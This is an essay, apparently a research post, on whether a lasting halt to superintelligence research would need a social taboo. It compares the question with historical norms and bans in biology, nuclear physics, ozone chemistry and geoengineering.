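If a halt eventually needs a taboo, campaigners may not have to create it before a law passes. A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Behavioral Economics and the Law* describes how laws can work indirectly by changing what people think is right. The state then needs to monitor them less, perhaps drastically less. In Bicchieri's terms, a new law changes people's expectations, because they learn from it that others disapprove of the act and will probably stop doing it. Researchers with private doubts could then leave the field without looking like cowards.

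In The Spectator's *The Wiki Man* (2014), a columnist guessed that if Britain repealed its smoking ban, most restaurants would keep the rule because people had tried it and preferred it. But smoking is an unusually easy case, because anyone nearby can smell a breach and most people dislike the smell.

French kings had much less success in stopping duelling. Louis XIII outlawed it in 1626, and he and Louis XIV had officers executed for taking part. But duelling was central to the norms of the French military, so an officer who obeyed the king risked disgrace among the people whose opinion mattered most to him. VoxEU uses the ban as an example of how a conflict with existing norms can make a law ineffective.

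AI research in 2026 partly resembles both cases. Much of the public already dislikes the idea of superintelligence, so a ban might confirm what they think, as the smoking ban did. Leading AI researchers are more like the officers, because their colleagues admire them for the work that the law would forbid. A ban would probably create a norm among the public fairly quickly. Among researchers, it would probably do so only after companies had stopped hiring for the work and universities had stopped teaching it, which could take ten or twenty years. Until then the halt would depend on law, inspection and fear, and a taboo might not follow.

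How the law is written also matters. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* suggests that research might slow if the FBI felt it had a mandate to investigate attempts at AGI, even if it had to charge people with some loosely related crime. Research might well slow, but Yudkowsky asks that force be predictable and easy to avoid, and prosecutions of this kind are neither. Researchers who saw colleagues prosecuted on a pretext might blame the government and sympathise with the people the law was meant to stigmatise.

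### More surveillance or a stronger norm

A simple model of one researcher's decision shows what a norm saves. Let G be what the researcher expects to gain by breaking the law, p the chance of getting caught, F the legal penalty, S the loss of standing that follows discovery, and M the researcher's own moral discomfort. Someone who weighs these things will obey if:

p(F + S) + M > G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain from offending (G) is 10, the legal penalty (F) is 20, and stigma (S) and moral discomfort (M) are zero. To deter people, the police must catch more than half of all offenders. If stigma adds another 20 to the penalty, they need to catch just over a quarter. But stigma does nothing if they catch nobody, since people don't know whom to shun. Moral discomfort deters people even when nobody would find out. If M is 8 and there is no stigma, catching just over one offender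 in ten is enough, and if M is more than 10, the police need not catch anyone. Informed fear reduces G, and makes it negative for anyone who expects the project to kill them. People with a full taboo would not weigh the gain against the penalty at all.

A government could raise the penalty instead. Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that countries explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. However, juries and officials may hesitate to impose severe penalties for an act they don't think is very wrong, so such penalties also work better when there is a norm against the act.

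If the norm is weak, inspectors also have to monitor smaller machines sooner. Suppose they start with clusters of more than 16 H100s and lower the limit as fast as methods improve. If research continues at its normal pace and methods improve sixfold a year, they will have to monitor single H100s after about a year and a half. If law, fear and disapproval together cut progress to a tenth of that pace, it will take about 15 years. After that, they would have to monitor consumer computers too. Barnett and colleagues say the technology for this is not ready. Scher and colleagues doubt that it could be done, and consider it morally undesirable even if it could.

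*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a halt that would eventually end. It argues that monitoring probably couldn't last forever, because researchers would find much more efficient methods or somebody would get round the ban. It proposes using several decades of halt to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, in the hope that much cleverer researchers could then build superintelligence safely. Law and inspection would have to last until that worked. A modest norm and inspections of data centres might be enough for 15 years, but 50 years would require either a much stronger norm among researchers or much closer monitoring of everyone's computers.

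## Forbidden research in biology

If a fifty-year halt needs either close monitoring of everyone's computers or a strong norm among researchers, it matters whether researchers have ever kept a norm that strong. Advocates of a taboo usually point to examples from biology. Colbourn and Miller both cited human cloning. Biologists have also condemned editing the genes of future children, turning germs into weapons and, most recently, building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules. In all four cases someone was tempted to do the condemned work, and in two of them someone did it.

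### Human reproductive cloning

To clone an animal, biologists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy, then transfer the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. In February 1997 a team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that it had cloned an adult sheep this way. The team's 277 reconstructed eggs produced one lamb, Dolly.

People immediately began to worry about human cloning. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. That November, UNESCO's member states declared human reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity, and 19 European countries signed a protocol against it in January 1998. In 2001, Gallup found that nearly nine in ten Americans thought cloning humans was morally wrong. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*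 (1997) that people should trust their revulsion at cloning even if they could not fully explain it, which comes close to explicitly recommending a taboo.

Miller's account, in which revulsion came first and the bans followed, is roughly right but slightly too simple, since Germany outlawed the cloning of human embryos in 1990, years before Dolly. Britain also passed a law on embryos in 1990, before anyone knew that Dolly's method would work, and in November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the law did not cover embryos made that way. Cloning a baby was then apparently legal, but Parliament banned it in less than three weeks. A strong norm against cloning babies helped Parliament act that quickly, because hardly any politician wanted to argue for leaving the gap open.

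Almost everyone involved wanted to forbid cloning babies, but countries could not agree on a treaty because they disagreed over how much else to forbid. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty at the United Nations that covered only cloning babies. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries wanted to allow. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and in March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration. A similar dispute in Congress kept the United States from passing a federal ban.

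A few people said they would try to clone a human anyway. Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced his plans in 1998, and the fertility specialists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos announced theirs in 2001. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. None of them produced evidence of a cloned baby. They received a lot of publicity, most of it hostile, and reputable laboratories stayed away.

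Either a taboo or the danger of the procedure would explain this restraint. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Using cells from a fetus, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogates and got two healthy babies. Using cells from adult monkeys, they used 42 surrogates, and the only two babies died soon after birth. A doctor cloning humans with that success rate would have to recruit dozens of women and expect miscarriages and dead infants. Clinton's bioethics advisers opposed cloning a child in 1997 chiefly because it was unsafe. They proposed a ban that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, which is a sign of caution rather than a taboo.

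There is also little demand for human cloning. Infertile couples can use IVF or donors, though some bereaved parents would presumably pay more for a cloned child than the tens of thousands of dollars that some pet owners pay for a cloned dog. Most people oppose selling human organs and nearly every country forbids it, yet an illegal trade persists because patients die without transplants. Colbourn was right that cloning has no black market for the police to shut down, but the comparison with organs suggests that this is largely because demand is low and nobody needs a clone to survive.

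The best evidence for a taboo is that no clinic openly offers human cloning even in the American states that have no cloning law of their own. But those states are not entirely free of legal restraint, because the Food and Drug Administration maintains that anyone attempting it would need its permission.

### Heritable genome editing

Parents have more reason to want an edited embryo than a cloned one, because editing might spare their child a disease that runs in the family. A biologist can change a gene in an embryo with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, and the child may later pass the change on. CRISPR is cheap, and fertility clinics already know how to do the rest of the procedure.

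In April 2015, Chinese researchers published the first report of gene editing in human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already had laws against it, but the scientists themselves opposed it only until those conditions were met.

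It lasted three years, until November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already reliably prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the girls gained little for the risk. He Jiankui had drafted ethical principles for the field, hired a publicist and recorded videos for YouTube. He seems to have expected controversy followed by admiration, as had happened with the inventors of IVF.

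More than 120 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos only in a 2003 guideline that carried no criminal penalties, so the court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

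Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans beforehand. Some advised him against going ahead, but none alerted the public. This is a serious failure, because colleagues can notice things that an inspector never would, and advocates of a taboo hope it will make colleagues act on what they notice. The scientists apparently found it much easier to disapprove privately than to inform on a colleague. Legal protection for whistleblowers, such as that in MIRI's draft treaty, may be part of the remedy.

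The punishment may have deterred others, since no other scientist announced an edited baby in the next few years. But He Jiankui's disgrace did not last. He left prison in 2022, set up a laboratory in Beijing, and soon proposed editing embryos to protect people from Alzheimer's disease.

By 2025 investors were interested too. Manhattan Genomics, an American start-up, said it wanted to correct disease-causing mutations in embryos. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among its backers. Companies were now issuing press releases and hiring staff in pursuit of the same eventual aim as the scientist who had worked in secret in 2018 and gone to prison.

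The American public probably didn't have much of a taboo on editing babies' genes to begin with. In July 2018, four months before the twins were announced, the Pew Research Center found that 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth. Only 19% thought so if the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. Opinion depended heavily on the benefit, as it did in the experiments on nuclear strikes. Preventive and Manhattan Genomics both describe their work as preventing disease, and that kind of redescription softened people's outrage in Tetlock's research.

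The scientists' norm was also conditional from the start. If researchers refuse to do something because it is not yet safe, they invite others to make it safe. In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which again sets an end date for the refusal. Most AI scientists who want a prohibition on superintelligence have also asked for a conditional one, and companies will probably claim before long to have met the conditions.

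### Biological weapons

People have long felt revulsion at the use of poison and disease in war, and the Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in 1925. As with nuclear weapons, the prohibition covered use but not manufacture, and governments kept making biological weapons. Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of people in China with germs and experiments during the 1930s and 1940s, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept programmes after the Second World War.

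President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His officials doubted that such weapons added much to the power of a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. This strategic calculation helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972. The convention forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. It has 189 members, and no government today admits to having biological weapons or wanting them.

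The Soviet Union agreed to be one of the convention's three official custodians. At about the same time it greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked at dozens of sites on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

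Most of the people who did this work were ordinary biologists, doctors and engineers. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly cheating too. In Bicchieri's terms, he lacked the expectation that others would comply. Secrecy also kept the scientists away from people who might have shunned them, and their institutes rewarded them with good pay and promotion. The West later welcomed Pasechnik and Alibek, and hardly any of the others suffered for taking part.

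This counts heavily against the fourth premise, that a taboo can stop research, if the premise means a taboo on its own. Soviet leaders probably only pretended to share the taboo, as a defender of the premise could point out, but their diplomats condemned biological weapons as firmly as anyone, so nobody outside could tell. Governments that relied on a taboo to stop AI research would have the same difficulty judging each other's sincerity. Inspectors with a right to visit Biopreparat's plants would have had a fair chance of exposing the programme, so the Soviet case is a better argument for adding inspection to a norm than for giving up on norms.

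Private groups have been less successful. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with chemists and doctors among its members, tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. The attacks failed because its preparations were harmless, and the cult turned to sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult's incompetence saved Tokyo from anthrax, but incompetence will not protect people if the dangerous knowledge becomes easy to use.

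### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with a right-handed sugar. Chemists can already make the opposite forms of some of these molecules. Mirror life would be an organism, most likely a bacterium, made entirely of these opposite forms.

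Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because living things recognise molecules by shape. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that human antibodies would not work against a mirror bacterium and that antibiotics might not either. The viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might fail to detect it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it.

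Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, with no obvious effect. The European Union, the United States and China all later funded work towards it. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (*MIT Technology Review*), the synthetic biologist John Glass recalls that "everybody thought this was cool" at a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation in 2019. The participants hoped that mirror microbes could make drugs that would not provoke the immune system. Another biologist, Kate Adamala, told Zimmer (2024) of the *New York Times* that a mirror cell would be "a second tree of life". These scientists had the ability and funding to pursue mirror life, and the prospect of a major scientific achievement tempted them.

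Then many of them changed their minds. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They asked funders not to support the creation of mirror life. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they also asked scientists to pause research in the area. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the signatories included two Nobel laureates and some of the researchers who had shared a $3 million grant in 2019 to work towards a mirror cell.

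The 1992 warning described a possibility, but by 2024 specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology had spent months checking whether anything would stop a mirror bacterium. They also looked for countermeasures, such as mirror viruses that would infect mirror bacteria. Glass told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that none of them had found one good enough to save the biosphere. The people who had wanted to build a mirror bacterium took part in this work, so the new warning must have been much harder to dismiss as the anxiety of outsiders.

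Researchers seem to have heeded the warning. Adamala said in 2025 that almost everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The newsletter SNS's *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) reports that Ting Zhu, a leading researcher in the field, did not sign the warning. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders confirmed they would not pay for the creation of mirror life, and that some told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid making it easier.

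Governments followed more slowly. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to set "red lines" well before anyone could cross them. On 20 July the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose their existing grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. According to a footnote, stopping such work everywhere, including at private companies, would take new legislation. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research, so an American could design a mirror bacterium on a computer, or try to build one with private money, without violating the policy.

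Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report from *Science*, reports that no government had banned mirror-life research by statute by that summer and that some scientists thought a ban premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist and one of the sceptics, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He may have a point, because a mirror bacterium could not digest most natural sugars. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, so it would be rash to rely on the bacterium starving.

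Of the four cases, the norm against creating mirror bacteria is the closest to what advocates want for AI. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the norm rests entirely on argument. It went from a scientific paper to a US government funding ban in 19 months, and it has also spread to China. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), issued in February by an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation, describes it as a shared view that mirror organisms "should never be created".

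That "never" is stronger than the scientists' own wording. They originally concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to JCVI, the American research institute where Glass works. New evidence could therefore end the restriction, which "never" does not allow. If "never" becomes the usual wording, a generation of biologists may grow up with something like a taboo, even though it began as a judgement about risk.

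Mirror life research is not yet unthinkable. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a 2025 meeting where more than 125 people discussed how governance and public dialogue could keep up with the science, rather than whether the work should ever take place. People who found the work unthinkable would not normally meet to discuss how to govern it.

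The norm has also been easy to keep so far. Nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria seem to have few substantial benefits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Biologists who want mirror molecules for medicines can make them without a living cell. Nobody is yet able to break the norm, either. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, says it might become possible to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The norm against gene-edited babies also seemed strong until laboratories had a cheap tool for making them.

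By then biologists will have had to decide which earlier steps to forbid. Researchers have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and others are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch. Each project has good uses, but together they could give someone most of what a mirror cell requires. According to Ireland, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the 2024 warning, said at the end of 2025 that such research might inadvertently make mirror cells possible. A taboo on mirror cells alone would not restrain this research, and a taboo on superintelligence alone has the same problem.

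The scientists most worried about mirror life do not expect disapproval to be enough. Slashdot reports that nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025, and that many of them felt self-regulation was insufficient. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, would rather track purchases than trust a rogue scientist to hold back. Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) describes his proposal to record all the synthetic DNA sequences that laboratories produce, so that investigators could look them up later. Companies that make DNA to order already screen many orders for dangerous pathogens. Like counting AI chips, these controls work on people regardless of what they believe.

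### Whether a taboo was enough, and whether it was needed

A taboo could be enough if almost everyone obeys it, or only if nobody ever breaks it. Biology offers decent evidence that taboos can meet the first standard. Most scientists who could have edited a baby did not, and those closest to building a mirror cell gave it up. Only cloning has met the second standard despite real attempts, and it is the case where danger and weak demand most help the taboo. Breaking the taboo on editing babies has hardly mattered to the rest of the world, because the three edited children, whatever the wrong done to them, are no threat to anyone else. Breaking a taboo on AI research even once would matter enormously if a single project could build an uncontrollable superintelligence.

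The cloning record is also too short to tell us much about how strong the norm against cloning babies is. By the same arithmetic as for a halt, a norm with a 1% chance of failing each year would survive the nearly thirty years since Dolly about 74% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance about 97% of the time, so the record hardly helps distinguish them. A norm with a 5% chance of failing each year would last thirty years about one time in five. It may be fairer to start counting in 2018, when the cloned monkeys made a human clone look feasible. The 5% norm would survive the nine years since then 63% of the time.

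Even if all four cases had been complete successes, they could not show that a taboo is necessary. A counterexample to the strict reading would be a lasting halt without a taboo, and advocates who choose their examples because a taboo was present cannot find one.

Counterexamples may also be hard to find because, as Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog essay, people remember frightening weapons and failed treaties but largely forget the projects that governments quietly dropped. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which they abandoned. The essay also lists a Soviet precursor of the internet, French hovertrains and a design for a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The motives included cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments and sometimes moral concern, and it is often difficult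 to say which was decisive. Restraint without strong feelings leaves fewer speeches and petitions behind, so historians are most likely to miss the cases that would count against the need for a taboo.

The four biological cases have the opposite problem, since each comes with several good reasons to hold back. Cloning would probably injure the child, germs are unreliable weapons, and a mirror bacterium could kill its maker. Isolating the taboo's effect would require a technology that was safe for its users, clearly profitable and widely available, but that people still refused for decades, and biology has not yet produced such a case.

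## Moratoria that ended, and bans that held without a taboo

A lasting halt without a taboo would be the strongest evidence against the strict reading if, as with AI research, people badly wanted to do the forbidden thing, could do it in secret and found it easier every year. Moratoria that soon ended support the need for a taboo only if they ended because too few people thought the work was wrong.

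Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) sorts technology moratoria by outcome. Scientists or governments soon lifted some, such as those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. Others became lasting law, such as the bans on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. The sorting is useful, but it doesn't explain why a moratorium lasts.

### Keeping fission results secret

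In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split released two or more neutrons, a chain reaction and a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared something like this since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately instead of publishing them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested this to him.

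The historian Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how the plan nearly succeeded anyway. In March the Columbia physicists found that fission does release neutrons. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold the papers back. Leading British physicists promised their support, a laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold its future results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

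Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. It had already reported that fission releases neutrons, and on 7 April it sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, above the true figure of about 2.5. Columbia then released its papers too. The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some of them alerted the British and German governments.

Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but the team had other reasons to refuse. They thought a bomb was many years away. They expected others to publish first, which might cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already made their discovery, so it seemed to be public already. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made it more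 credible. In Bicchieri's terms, they did not expect other physicists to comply.

A year later, a similar plan worked. In the spring of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which decided whether to hold them back. Breit expected the journals to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the big physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful.

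The secrecy may have affected the war. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it quiet. German physicists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. MIRI's *New report* (2015), on a case study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project was far behind for other reasons.

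There was no taboo on nuclear research in 1939 or 1940. The strongest moral feeling in 1939 was against secrecy, and many AI researchers share it. By 1940 the war had changed physicists' minds, and Breit's plan had made silence less damaging to their careers. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications that would have made their names. Similar incentives might help keep dangerous AI methods out of journals. But the physicists kept working on fission and built the bomb, so this is a precedent for hiding research from rivals rather than stopping it.

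### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Mertz dropped the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) quotes her recollection of believing "that we shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering". Her refusal did not keep others out of the field, and in 1973 another student from Berg's laboratory, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, put animal genes into bacteria.

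In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking colleagues to stop such experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", although outsiders could hardly have checked this in the Soviet Union. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work with precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks and showers. For some other experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

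The moratorium ended because its organisers had meant it to be short, so we can learn little from it about how long an open-ended one would have lasted. But there were already signs of strain. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi reports that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. A twenty-year halt would have required biologists to resist much greater commercial pressure than the seven-month one did.

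The guidelines lasted far longer than the moratorium. Legislators proposed laws on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine. Scientists followed the guidelines partly from professional duty and partly because NIH could withdraw their funding. They may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes about five years of angry hearings and town meetings after Asilomar, during which opponents asked courts to forbid the experiments. NIH proposed replacing the guidelines only in August 2026, after nearly fifty years (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

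The NIH guidelines are a good example of long-lasting control over research without a taboo, but they allowed most of the work to continue, and NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the dangers were small. The leading AI companies also don't depend on government grants.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters germs to make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days but resumed after about a year.

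In October 2014, after several accidents in its own laboratories, the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It said the pause would last while it worked out a policy, and lifted it in December 2017 when it had a procedure for reviewing proposals. This pause, too, ended because it had served its purpose, not because the research wasn't taboo.

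The restrictions since 2025 have no end date. President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, after the Covid pandemic made many people suspicious of it. That order led to the policy of July 2026, which also bars federal money for creating mirror bacteria. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such work. The policy covers seven kinds of experiment, including those that help a germ spread or evade the immune system and those that recreate an extinct germ.

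Many of the scientists affected do not think gain-of-function research is wrong. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather spend money on making it safe. Scientists also disagree about what the policy covers. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 were still on hold that summer. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable.

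Advocates of a taboo can fairly cite this history. Over twelve years the government stopped funding the research, started again and then prohibited it, largely because the politics had changed. A president could reverse the latest policy without Congress. The rules would probably have been steadier if biologists and the public had shared a settled conviction that the work was wrong. But a statute would also have been harder to reverse than an executive order, so a taboo is not the only possible remedy.

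### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain informally stopped testing nuclear weapons. Barnett counts this as a moratorium that later became law, but leaves out that it collapsed first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, as did the United States, and the next month the Soviets set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and none of them has carried out such a test since. France and China did not join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Nobody has confirmed an atmospheric test by any country since 1980.

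Many people in the 1950s feared fallout, particularly after scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. Some opposed nuclear weapons on principle. But the governments that signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had no taboo on testing. They kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The treaty was fairly easy to keep because underground tests were an adequate substitute. It was also hard to break in secret. An explosion in the air produces a flash that satellites can detect. It also scatters radioactive debris, which is how American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators could not agree on inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

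Self-interest also helped. Leaders wanted to protect their own citizens from fallout, and the two superpowers had already learned a great deal from open-air testing. They could also expect the treaty to hinder other countries that wanted the bomb.

The treaty shows that a ban on a tempting military activity can last without a taboo. But it is a poor model for a halt to AI research, because weapons laboratories kept working. It is more like a ban on large training runs that still allows research on small machines. Governments might well keep to such a ban for decades, but they could go on improving their algorithms.

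### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. They first planned to halve CFC production, but soon decided to end it. Rich countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs by 1996, and poorer countries followed by 2010.

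The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is probably the best example of a worldwide ban that has lasted for decades without a taboo. Every country joined, and it has worked, though hardly anyone thought it shameful to own a fridge that used CFCs. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, mostly for old car air conditioners, and the buyers seem to have had few qualms.

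Substitutes explain much of its success. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted controls for years but was well placed to sell the replacements once the law took cheaper CFCs off the market. The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the country about $21 billion by 2075, and that it would gain more than $1 trillion even if no other country made them, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. In Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race, a country has good reason to pause whatever others do only when it expects a catastrophe to be many times as bad as winning would be good.

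Barnett doubts that countries could keep up a long AI pause, partly because they cannot get rid of tax havens, which profit by staying outside the rules. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined and by helping poorer members pay to replace the chemicals. Governments could do the same with AI chips, since so few companies make them, but they could not easily cut a country off from ideas.

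Some Chinese factories broke the ban anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The cheating slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not wreck the treaty.

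A few years might be far too long for AI. A factory has to release thousands of tonnes of CFCs to have much effect on the atmosphere, whereas one secret project might be enough to build a superintelligence. The treaty also never had to restrict knowledge. Anyone could publish a better way of making CFCs, and governments wanted chemists to keep looking for replacements. Specialised AI could replace general systems for some purposes, such as reading scans, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted the power it expected from superintelligence.

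### The cancelled balloon flight

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project to study cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they arranged a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected in February. The project's advisers recommended a delay, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight in March. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released any dust.

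No law had stopped it. The objectors were worried about consequences, because they thought such technology might have catastrophic effects and would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Some people also feel that deliberately altering the sky is wrong in itself. So stigma, and possibly an early taboo, worked here without a ban.

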